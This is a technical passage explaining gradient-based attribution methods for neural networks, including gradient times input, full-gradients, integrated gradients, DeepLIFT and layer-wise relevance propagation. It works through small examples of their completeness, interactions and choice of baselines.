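### An exact sum that leaves out the selection of weights

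In each row of the table, the products add up to the output. This holds for every ReLU network without biases. If k is a positive number, then ReLU(ka) = k·ReLU(a), and multiplying by a weight matrix preserves the factor k as well. Scaling the input by k therefore scales the first hidden layer by k, then the second, and finally the output:

f(kx) = k·f(x).

Now differentiate both sides with respect to k. The right side gives f(x). On the left, each input kxᵢ grows at the rate xᵢ, so the chain rule gives the sum of xᵢ times the derivative of f with respect to feature i. Setting k to 1 gives

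x₁ ∂f/∂x₁ + … + xₙ ∂f/∂xₙ = f(x).

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves the same result by scaling the input up by a tiny amount. Such a network outputs zero for an all-zero input, so gradient times input satisfies completeness with a zero baseline.

However, the sum explains less in a ReLU network than in a linear classifier, whose weights are the same for every input. In a ReLU network, the input also determines which weights multiply its values, and the sum accounts only for the multiplication. In the first row of the table, x₁ receives the whole output of 2 and x₂ receives nothing. Yet changing x₂ from 1 to −1 turns off both units and reduces the output to 0, so x₂ determines whether x₁ counts. Although the arithmetic is exact, x₂'s score of 0 does not mean that x₂ was irrelevant.

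### Bias, saturation and interaction

When a network has biases or multiplies its inputs together, the scores may not even add up to the output. Each function below outputs 0 when its inputs are 0, so complete contribution scores would have to add up to its output.

| Function | Input | Output | Gradient | Sum of gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
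| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁x₂ | (2, 3) | 6 | (3, 2) | 12 |

In the first function, the products leave out the bias of −1. In a linear classifier, the bias cancels out when the baseline's output is subtracted from the input's, but the effective bias of a ReLU network can differ between the input and the baseline. Here it is −1 at (1, 1) but 0 at (0, 0), where the unit is off.

The second function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is above its baseline value. Sarpong and Commey call this gradient saturation. It can occur whenever the input contains more evidence than the model's output requires. Integrated gradients, which a later section covers, addresses this by averaging the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input.

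In the third function, the two features interact. Setting either one to zero removes all 6 points, so a score of 6 for each is correct when only one is removed. Together, however, the scores add up to 12 because they count the same 6 points twice. The factor of two follows from the scaling argument, since multiplying both inputs by k multiplies their product by k², and the derivative of k² at k = 1 is 2. Networks with gates, such as the LSTM networks once common for text, contain such products.

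Interactions between inputs can also make contribution scores misleading even when the scores add up to the output. For positive inputs, ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) returns the smaller of the two numbers. At (2, 3) the output is 2 and the gradient is (1, 0), so gradient times input attributes the whole output to x₁. But setting either input to zero would reduce the output to zero.

In *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a related failure, in which two features cancel. In their example, a unit estimates the risk of a heart attack as ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂), where x₁ indicates chest pain and x₂ indicates that the pain gets worse with breathing. For a patient with both symptoms, the unit computes ReLU(−0.1) = 0, and both gradients are zero. Without x₂ the output would have been 0.9, so the second symptom evidently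 mattered. Checking for completeness does not reveal the problem, because the output is also 0 at the baseline, so two scores of 0 have the correct sum. In the fully connected networks that Dejl and colleagues analysed, an average of 49% of the neurons were involved in conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect. They propose a method that tracks positive and negative influences separately so that they cannot cancel.

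### Giving the biases their own scores

Srinivas and Fleuret repair the sum by scoring the biases too. For a ReLU network with biases bⱼ, they prove that

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ ∂f/∂bⱼ.

The proof treats each bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so the scaling argument applies to it, and the extra inputs contribute the second sum. The two sets of terms together are called the full-gradients.

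For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), the features contribute 2 and the bias contributes −1, which gives the correct output of 1. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the outer bias contributes 1 and the inner bias contributes 0 because its unit is off. The method extends to other functions by treating the difference between the output and the sum of each input times its gradient as an implicit bias. For example, the tangent to x₁x₂ at (2, 3) is 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6, so the features contribute 12 and the implicit bias contributes −6, which gives the correct output of 6.

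The input and bias terms now add up exactly to the output without a baseline, which Srinivas and Fleuret regard as an advantage. But this does not always answer the original question. In the saturation example, the method attributes the whole output to a constant inside the network and none of it to x, although the output would have been 0 if x had been 0. In the product example, the total is correct by definition, because the implicit bias is whatever was missing from the sum.

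The bias terms can be large in practice. Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales each unit with averages recorded during training, and Srinivas and Fleuret found that the implicit biases from these averages are often much larger than the ordinary ones. In a convolutional network, each filter's bias terms form a grid that lines up with the image, so they can be drawn as a map. Srinivas and Fleuret's FullGrad method resizes these maps and adds them to the map of gradient times input. It usually takes absolute values before adding, so the final map no longer sums to the output. Srinivas and Fleuret present it as an approximation.

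### Completeness and weak dependence

Srinivas and Fleuret added scores for biases because they had proved that a map with only one score per feature cannot have both of the properties they wanted. The first is weak dependence on the input, which means that the map depends only on the weights and bias of the linear region containing the input, so it is the same throughout that region. The raw gradient has this property. The second is a broad form of completeness, which means that a fixed formula can recover the output from the map and the input. When there is a baseline, the formula must use the maps for both the input and the baseline, along with the input and baseline themselves, to recover the difference between their outputs.

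If completeness means that the scores add up to the output, scores that stay the same throughout a region cannot be complete, because the output varies within it. The theorem extends this result to every other formula for recovering the output from the map and the input. With n features, a region has n effective weights and one effective bias, but a saliency map has only n numbers, so two different linear functions must share a map. These functions cannot agree on every input in the region, so no formula can recover both outputs from the same map and input. A baseline in another region does not help in general, because the formula would work only if the biases of the two functions differed by the same amount in both regions. The exceptions are networks without biases and cases where the input and the baseline lie in the same region.

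The counting step also requires the map to change continuously as the weights change. Otherwise, someone could encode two numbers as one by alternating their digits. Such a map would be useless to a reader, so this exception matters little in practice.

The theorem rules out only explanations that consist of one score per feature and nothing else. Reporting the effective bias, a single number, alongside the gradient is enough to satisfy both properties, because the gradient and the bias together give the output anywhere in the region.

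Srinivas and Fleuret use integrated gradients to illustrate a drawback of choosing completeness. Their function equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, the scores are (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The ranking of the features changes even though all three inputs lie in the second region, where the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. A contribution score should behave this way, because the output depends more on x₂ along the first part of the path from zero, though Srinivas and Fleuret call the result counter-intuitive. The example is better evidence of a difference between sensitivity and contribution than of an error in either measurement.

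### Groups of features

Sensitivity-n requires the scores of every group of n features to add up to the change in output when that group is removed. Ancona and colleagues prove that only linear models allow this for every n. They argue that any nonlinear model has two features whose joint removal has a different effect from the two separate removals added together. For example, removing either feature from x₁x₂ at (2, 3) lowers the output by 6, so each score must be 6. Removing both also lowers the output by 6, so the two scores must add up to 6. No attribution method can meet both requirements.

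Interactions between features are more of an obstacle to contribution scores than curvature is. The function x₁² + x₂² is not linear, but removing one feature has the same effect whatever the value of the other, so the scores from removing features one at a time add up to the effect of removing both. Gradient times input still gives the wrong scores for this function, because it doubles each square.

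No method can fully pass the test on a deep network, so Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one came. For each input and group size, they drew 100 random groups of features and calculated the correlation between the summed scores and the actual change in output. They averaged these correlations over a thousand inputs per dataset and used groups of up to about 80% of all features. The networks included digit classifiers with four kinds of nonlinear function, a small network for colour photographs, the much larger Inception V3, and two classifiers of film reviews.

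Scores from removing features one at a time perfectly matched the effect of removing a single feature, by construction, but their correlation with the effect of removing a group fell steadily as the groups grew. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did better for large groups. In one image of a handwritten zero, deleting pixels in the order ranked by single removal reduced the class score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. Single removal may miss the importance of the white patch in the middle of the digit because the model can do without many of its pixels individually.

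Doubling every score leaves the correlation unchanged, so a method that assigned 12 points to an output of 6 could still get a perfect correlation. The results therefore show how well each method predicts which groups matter more than others, but not whether its scores are the right size.

### Lost signs and noisy gradients

The raw gradient has problems even as a measure of sensitivity alone. Ancona and colleagues left maps of its absolute value out of their comparison because such maps lose the sign. They found that removing some pixels raised a class's score, which confirmed that inputs contain evidence against a class. But keeping the sign is not a simple remedy, because all the gradient-based methods often got the sign wrong on Inception V3. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which tests maps on networks with planted triggers,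 reports that gradient maps consistently needed absolute values to do well.

Raw gradients of image classifiers also look noisy, with strong and weak pixels scattered across the picture. *SmoothGrad* (2017) suggests that the derivative fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image. It shows that the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values swing widely along a short line through the space of images. It proposes averaging the gradients over many copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

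Taking a derivative exaggerates fine detail. The function sin(100x) never exceeds 1, but its derivative, 100·cos(100x), reaches 100. A ripple too small to affect a prediction can therefore dominate the gradient. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) states more generally that the gradient amplifies high-frequency features, while averaging over perturbed inputs suppresses them.

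Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) show in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that gradients can vary more erratically between nearby inputs as networks get deeper. They built networks with one input, 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer and random weights, then computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next, but with 24 it looked like white noise, with neighbouring values unrelated.

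They explain this by counting paths through the network. Suppose that in each layer, half the units are on for any given input and a quarter are on for both of two inputs. A unit that is on for the first input then has an even chance of being on for the second. A path through L layers contributes to both gradients only if every unit along it is on for both inputs, so the correlation between the gradients is 1/2ᴸ, or about 0.001 after ten layers.

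This result concerns untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. Its assumption about shared units also fits two unrelated inputs better than two nearly identical photographs. In residual networks, which add each layer's input back to its output, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L when the network also uses batch normalization. Shattering is a plausible source of noise in saliency maps, but the proof does not establish how much of the noise in a trained classifier's maps comes from it.

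A noisy gradient may still accurately describe a jagged function. Averaging the gradient over added noise gives the gradient of a smoothed version of the network, not of the network that made the prediction. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) calls this mismatch an explanation gap. It argues that ReLU networks sometimes do rely on individual pixels, in which case a smoother map would hide that reliance.

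### Class score or probability?

A gradient map also depends on which output a researcher differentiates. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g(x) to every class score. This preserves the differences between scores, and therefore every probability, but adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each class score. Because g can be any function, someone could give a classifier almost any raw gradient map without changing its predictions. The earlier example of adding a constant to one feature's weight in every class is the linear case.

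*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, a standard image network. A change of this kind badly distorted the heat maps computed from class scores but left those computed from probabilities unchanged.

The gradient of a probability compares classes automatically. Writing ∇ for the gradient, p for the probabilities and z for the class scores, the derivative of softmax gives

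∇p_c = p_c Σₖ pₖ(∇z_c − ∇zₖ).

Each rival class k counts in proportion to its probability, and g cancels in every difference. In the earlier three-class example, class A had weights (2, 1), B had (2, −1) and C had (0, 1), and their scores were 7, 5 and 1. The gradient of A's score is (2, 1), so feature 1 ranks first. The gradient of A's probability is about (0.004, 0.209), so feature 2 ranks first, by a factor of more than 50. This is because B holds nearly all the remaining probability, and A and B have the same weight on feature 1. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the same formula for Grad-CAM, which makes coarse maps from a late layer of an image network. Subtracting the rivals' maps removes regions that belong to another object in the picture.

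Probabilities also have a drawback, because their gradients shrink when the model is confident. If a two-class model gives its answer a probability of 0.999, the formula multiplies the difference between the two gradients by 0.999 × 0.001, and the result is so close to zero that small disturbances can swamp it. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally prefers probabilities but recommends class scores for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. It also suggests the logarithm of the probability, which removes the factor p_c but still gives a small gradient when the model is confident. Tests have not settled the choice. In the backdoor benchmark, gradient methods sometimes did better with probabilities and sometimes with class scores.

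Taking the gradient of the difference between two class scores avoids both difficulties, because g cancels and the gradient does not shrink as the model becomes confident. The researcher has to name the rival class, but someone asking why the model chose A usually has one in mind.

Class-score gradients can be arbitrary, yet those of ordinary classifiers often outline the object. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that this happens because the class scores also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. They treat each score as the logarithm of an unnormalized probability density over images. The gradient would then point towards more typical pictures of the class, and it could follow an object's outline without showing how the network tells that class from the others. They advise against using class-score gradients to explain predictions. Their proof shows that predictions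 alone cannot rule out a misleading g, but not that training produces one. Gradients of the loss or the probability can also be manipulated, since a fine enough ripple in the network's output changes them greatly while barely changing the predictions.

### Smoother and more robust models

If the problem is the shape of the function, changing the model may help more than changing the explanation method. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to photographs that left the VGG-16 network's output almost the same but gave the saliency map a shape of their choosing. For instance, they made a picture of a dog produce the saliency map of a cat. The manipulation worked for all six explanation methods they tried.

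They traced the instability to curvature. One unit is enough to see the connection. If a model computes H(w·x), its gradient is H′(w·x)w, and Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, show that moving from x to x′ changes the gradient by at most

max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖.

For a ReLU, H′ jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so no such limit exists. Softplus, which is (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βa)) for an input a, rounds off the corner. Its second derivative is at most β/4, so halving β halves the limit. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a similar bound for whole softplus networks, and replacing the ReLUs with softplus when computing the map largely undid their manipulations. For a single unit, this replacement is equivalent to averaging gradients over a particular kind of noise, as *SmoothGrad* does. However, the map then describes the softplus network rather than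 the original. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) avoids this mismatch by training with softplus, and finds that penalizing large weights and curvature makes the maps even more stable.

Adversarial training is another approach. At each step, the developer finds the small change to a training image that harms the prediction most, and trains the network to resist it. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the largest change in a linear score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training against such changes therefore favours a small sum, which tends to leave a few large weights and many near zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinite data and width and vanishing ε. The proof uses a closely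 related training objective, which gave very similar results to adversarial training in the paper's experiments on small photographs.

Adversarial training also changes where the gradients are large. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, then trained new networks on only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. With rankings from standard residual networks on two photograph datasets, the lowest-ranked pixels predicted the class better when less than 40% of each image was kept. With rankings from adversarially trained networks, the highest-ranked pixels predicted it better, as a reader of the saliency map would expect.

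One possible reason is what Shah and colleagues call feature leakage, in which the gradient map for one image marks places where other images have their evidence. They observed it on an artificial dataset where each image stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 and a meaningless patch, with the digit at the top or the bottom at random. Standard networks classified 99.99% of the images correctly, and blanking out the patch hardly ever changed a prediction, but the networks' gradients highlighted the patch as well as the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues also prove, for a simplified dataset and very wide networks with one hidden layer, that there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large everywhere a signal could appear.

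Leakage shows that large gradients do not identify the evidence in a particular image, but the gradients may still measure sensitivity correctly. Putting a digit where the patch is could well change the score, just as painting a motorbike on an empty street could. In the noise-free version of the simplified dataset, every position without the signal is zero, so gradient times input would single out the signal correctly. It is not guaranteed to do so on the images with a visible patch.

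On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made the gradient maps markedly sparser but reduced accuracy on unmodified images from 90.9% to 80.5%. The maps also changed less when the researchers added noise to the image, but they changed more relative to the changes in the class scores. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training recovered some of the stability lost on this second measure.

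Srinivas and Fleuret compared milder forms of training on CIFAR-100, a similar set with more classes. Penalizing large gradients reduced accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.6%, and the resulting gradients were better at identifying pixels the network didn't need. They were also better than the original, unpenalized network's own gradients at identifying pixels that the original network didn't need. Because they came from a different network, their success probably reflects what both networks had learned about the pictures, and they cannot reveal a quirk that only the original network has.

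## Can integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and relevance propagation restore exact contributions?

Gradient times input uses the gradient at a single point, so it misses how the output changes between the baseline and the input. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT account for that whole change, and in most networks their scores add up to it exactly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn, from the output back to the input. But when features interact, many divisions have the same total, and these methods often produce different ones.

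### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed drawing a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and averaging the gradient along it. The integrated-gradients score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient, and the factor in front is the distance the feature has moved.

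In the saturation example, gradient times input gave x a score of 0 at x = 2 for the flat-topped function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Integrated gradients, with a baseline of 0, averages the gradient from x = 0 to x = 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of that line and 0 on the second half, so the average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output.

The scores always have the right total because of the chain rule. As α increases, each feature moves at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the output changes at the rate

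Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ.

These changes along the line add up to f(x) − f(x′), and each term of the sum becomes one feature's score. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), integrated gradients gives 3 and 3, where gradient times input gave 6 and 6. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), it gives ½ and ½ instead of 1 and 1.

In practice, a program averages the gradient over a finite number of points. For the flat-topped function, the score is 0.8 with ten evenly spaced points and 0.98 with a hundred. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend comparing the total with the actual change in output and adding points if the two differ.

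Because the scores have an exact total, a developer can add them up over groups of features. In a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a particular protein, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of one prediction and all other pairs for −3%. In a related network, several atoms had identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours, which exposed a design fault. The network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs.

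### What an exact sum costs

In the earlier example from Srinivas and Fleuret, the function is x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. Two thirds of the line from the baseline (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the lower region. The average gradient for x₁ is ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 3 = 5/3, which gives a score of 1.5 × 5/3 = 2.5.

| Input | Gradient at the input | Share of the line in the lower region | Integrated gradients | Output |
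|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | 2/3 | 2.5 and 3.5 | 6 |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | 1/2 | 4 and 4 | 8 |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | 1/4 | 10 and 6 | 16 |

Someone using the scores to raise the output at (1.5, 1.5) would choose x₂, although a small increase in x₁ raises the output three times as much as the same increase in x₂.

The scores are still correct as contributions. The ReLU network

x₁ + 3x₂ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1)

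agrees with Srinivas and Fleuret's function in both regions, and its two features never interact. The part that depends on x₁ equals 2.5, 4 and 10 at the three inputs, so setting x₁ to zero lowers this network's output by exactly its score. The same is true of x₂.

### Paths and Shapley values

When features interact, the scores depend on the route from the baseline to the input. For example, x₁x₂ rises from 0 to 6 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 3). If x₁ rises first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ rises, so x₂ gets all 6 points. Reversing the order gives all 6 to x₁, and the straight line gives 3 to each. All three divisions are complete, because the scores add up to 6.

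Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. Averaging over several paths can also give such features equal scores. The Shapley value, described earlier, does this by averaging over every order of switching the features from baseline to actual values. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for computing or estimating Shapley values.

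Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, illustrate the division with a model that recognises a study room. Its output is 3 × book + 2 × book × desk × lamp, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. With all three present, the output is 5. Removing one object at a time gives scores of 5 for the book and 2 each for the desk and the lamp. These add up to 9 because each score includes the whole interaction. The Shapley value divides the interaction equally, giving 3⅔ to the book and ⅔ each to the desk and the lamp. Integrated gradients gives the same scores here.

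Deng and colleagues propose that an attribution method should give each feature all of its independent effect and divide each interaction entirely among the features involved. Integrated gradients, the Shapley value and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule meet these conditions, but the conditions don't specify how much of an interaction each feature should get. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of two numbers. At (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, while the Shapley value gives ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

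A uniqueness theorem singles out an attribution method only under particular conditions, so choosing a method still requires choosing which conditions to accept. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients. They then prove that the method is unique under other sets of conditions, one of which combines completeness, linearity, a zero score for unused features, and symmetric monotonicity. The Shapley value has its own uniqueness theorem, which uses a different symmetry condition.

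An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be added in far too many orders to try them all, so Shapley methods have to sample or approximate. They also run the model on mixtures of the input and the baseline that may not resemble anything in the training data. The user must decide what replaces an absent feature. Sarpong and Commey list a single fixed value as another option, alongside the interventional and observational choices described earlier.

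### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT handles the change from baseline to input one unit at a time, which takes a single backward pass. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, first run the network on the baseline and on the actual input, recording the value of every unit both times. At a nonlinear function f whose input changes from z′ to z, their Rescale rule replaces the derivative with

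(f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′).

For a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. The method multiplies the multipliers along each route through the network, adds the products across routes as backpropagation does, and multiplies the result for each feature by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 at (1, 1). Either feature alone is enough for that output, so removing one changes nothing, and the gradient is also zero. Occlusion and gradient times input therefore give both features a score of 0. In DeepLIFT with a zero baseline, the ReLU's input changes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio of output change to input change is ½. The negative signs before and after the ReLU cancel, and each feature receives ½.

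DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in its scores. For ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input gives x a score of 0 when x is just below 10 and slightly more than 10 when x is just above it, although the output barely changes. DeepLIFT's score equals the output, so it rises continuously from 0.

The Rescale rule can still hide an interaction between inputs. With a zero baseline, it gives the smaller number the whole score for min(x₁, x₂), as integrated gradients does. Shrikumar and colleagues' alternative, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions to a unit separately. It measures each group's effect with and without the other group, then averages the two measurements. When the network computes min(x₁, x₂) as ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), RevealCancel gives each number 1 point at (2, 3), the same as the Shapley value.

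### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, begins by giving the chosen output unit a relevance equal to its class score. Each unit then passes its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If unit j receives xᵢwᵢⱼ from each unit i, and zⱼ is the sum of these amounts plus the bias, the epsilon rule is

rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼ · rⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)).

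The small number ε prevents division by zero.

At (2, 1), the hidden units of ReLU(x₁ + 10x₂) − ReLU(10x₂) have values of 12 and 10, so the output is 2. Relevance propagation assigns these units relevances of 12 and −10. The first unit received 2 from x₁ and 10 from x₂, so it passes back 2 and 10. The second passes −10 back to x₂. In total, x₁ receives 2 and x₂ receives 0, the same scores as gradient times input.

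Shrikumar and colleagues prove in their earlier DeepLIFT paper that the two methods agree in networks with piecewise linear activations such as the ReLU, if the biases stay in the denominators and ε is negligible. Each hidden unit's value is a denominator in one layer and a factor in the numerator of the next, so it cancels. Only the weights along the active routes remain, and their products add up to the gradient.

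A larger ε changes the map. With ε = 0.1, a unit with zⱼ = 0.1 passes on half its relevance, while one with zⱼ = 10 passes on 99%. *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), explains that ε absorbs relevance where contributions are weak or contradict each other, which leaves a sparser and less noisy map. The absorbed relevance is missing from the total.

### A common form

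Ancona and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT and epsilon-LRP are both forms of backpropagation, each using its own ratio in place of the derivative at every nonlinearity. This makes them easy to program and to compare with the gradient methods.

| Method | Used in place of the derivative f′(z) | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | f′(z), unchanged | xᵢ |
| Epsilon-LRP | f(z)/z | xᵢ |
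| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (f(z) − f(z′))/(z − z′) | xᵢ − x′ᵢ |
| Integrated gradients | f′(z), with the whole network's gradient averaged along the line | xᵢ − x′ᵢ |

For a ReLU, f(z)/z equals the derivative, since both are 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Epsilon-LRP therefore coincides with gradient times input in every ReLU network. If a network has no biases and every nonlinearity satisfies f(0) = 0, a zero baseline gives z′ = 0 at every unit. DeepLIFT's ratio then becomes f(z)/z, so DeepLIFT coincides with epsilon-LRP.

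In a ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients with a zero baseline also equals gradient times input. Scaling the input does not switch any unit on or off in such a network, so the gradient is the same all along the line from the baseline to the input. All four methods then give the same map. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule is not equivalent to gradient times input in general, although Nielsen and colleagues state that it is. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, DeepLIFT gives 1 and gradient times input gives 0.

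The common form also shows where epsilon-LRP fails. The sigmoid function equals ½ at zero, so at z = 0.01 the ratio f(z)/z, which epsilon-LRP uses in place of the derivative, is about 50, while the derivative is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP concentrated the scores on a few features in networks with sigmoid or softplus units. GELU avoids this problem because it multiplies z by a number between 0 and 1, so f(z)/z stays in that range.

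DeepLIFT replaces each derivative with its average, whereas integrated gradients averages the product of all the derivatives. An average of products generally differs from a product of averages, but the two methods' scores were very highly correlated in most of Ancona and colleagues' tests. The exception was an LSTM network, which multiplies its units together. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the problem with ReLU(x₁ − 1)·ReLU(x₂), which outputs 1 at (2, 1). If DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative for the multiplication, as in their version, it gives 1 to each feature, a total of 2. Integrated gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25. The 2016 DeepLIFT paper had a special rule for products, which would give ½ and ½. These scores add up to the output but still differ from those of integrated gradients.

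### The same function in two networks

Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT and LRP because their scores can depend on how a network carries out a computation. They want implementation invariance, which means that two networks with equal outputs for every input should also have equal maps. Their example compares

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The two networks always agree, and both output 1 at (3, 1). With a zero baseline, the scores are as follows.

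| Method | Network that subtracts 1 late | Network that subtracts 1 early | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 | 1 |
| LRP, biases left out of the denominators | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 | 1 |
| LRP, biases kept in the denominators | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 | 2 |

Whether LRP gives different maps for the two networks, which compute the same function, depends on how it treats biases. Leaving biases out of the denominators shares their effect among the features, so the contributions add up to the output but the maps differ. If the biases are kept in, LRP equals gradient times input, which is the same for both networks but doesn't add up to the output. Integrated gradients avoids this trade-off because it depends only on the function.

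How serious this is depends on what someone wants explained. If they want to know how the output depends on the inputs, a difference between the two maps is an artefact. A developer studying the internal computation may reasonably care that one network subtracts 1 before combining the features, but a map of input scores is a poor way to find that out.

### Choosing a baseline

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT multiply by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore score zero even if the network recognises a black cat by its colour.

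Suppose a network detects an edge by computing ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where x₁ is a black pixel with value 0 and x₂ is a white pixel with value 1. The white pixel receives the whole score of 1 if the baseline is black, but the black pixel receives it if the baseline is white. Both baselines give an output of zero, so both satisfy Sundararajan and colleagues' recommendation that the model's score at the baseline should be close to zero.

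"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also recommends that a baseline contain no signal. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly until its "elephant" score was zero, but using it as the baseline for a photograph of an elephant would bring traces of the microscope into the map. The paper suggests black rather than random noise, partly because black gives cleaner pictures of edges. That reason concerns presentation, but the edge detector shows that the choice of baseline can also affect which side of an edge gets the credit.

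Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the reference input by asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, they use black because it is the background. For DNA, they use either the usual frequencies of the four letters or many shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the scores over the copies. Shuffled copies suit questions about letter order because they contain the same letters in a different order.

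Averaging over several baselines reduces the influence of any single one, as Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) note in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*. In the edge example, averaging over black and white gives each pixel a score of ½. The scores then add up to the output minus the average output at the baselines. The user still has to choose the baselines, and the average can hide that the maps from the two baselines were completely different.

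Epsilon-LRP, like gradient times input, has no baseline setting and implicitly uses zero. According to Ancona and colleagues, any baseline within the range of valid inputs is ambiguous. For example, a black pixel may stand for missing information or for the color black.

### Backward rules that forget the class

Since the epsilon rule offers nothing beyond gradient times input in ReLU networks, the case for LRP depends largely on its other rules. *Revisiting LRP*, a 2025 paper on transformers, presents LRP as a way to avoid the numerical instability and shattered gradients of gradient times input. The alpha-beta rule weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, with α − β = 1 to preserve the total. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺ rule, a common choice for image networks, which ignores negative contributions and divides a unit's relevance among its positive ones.

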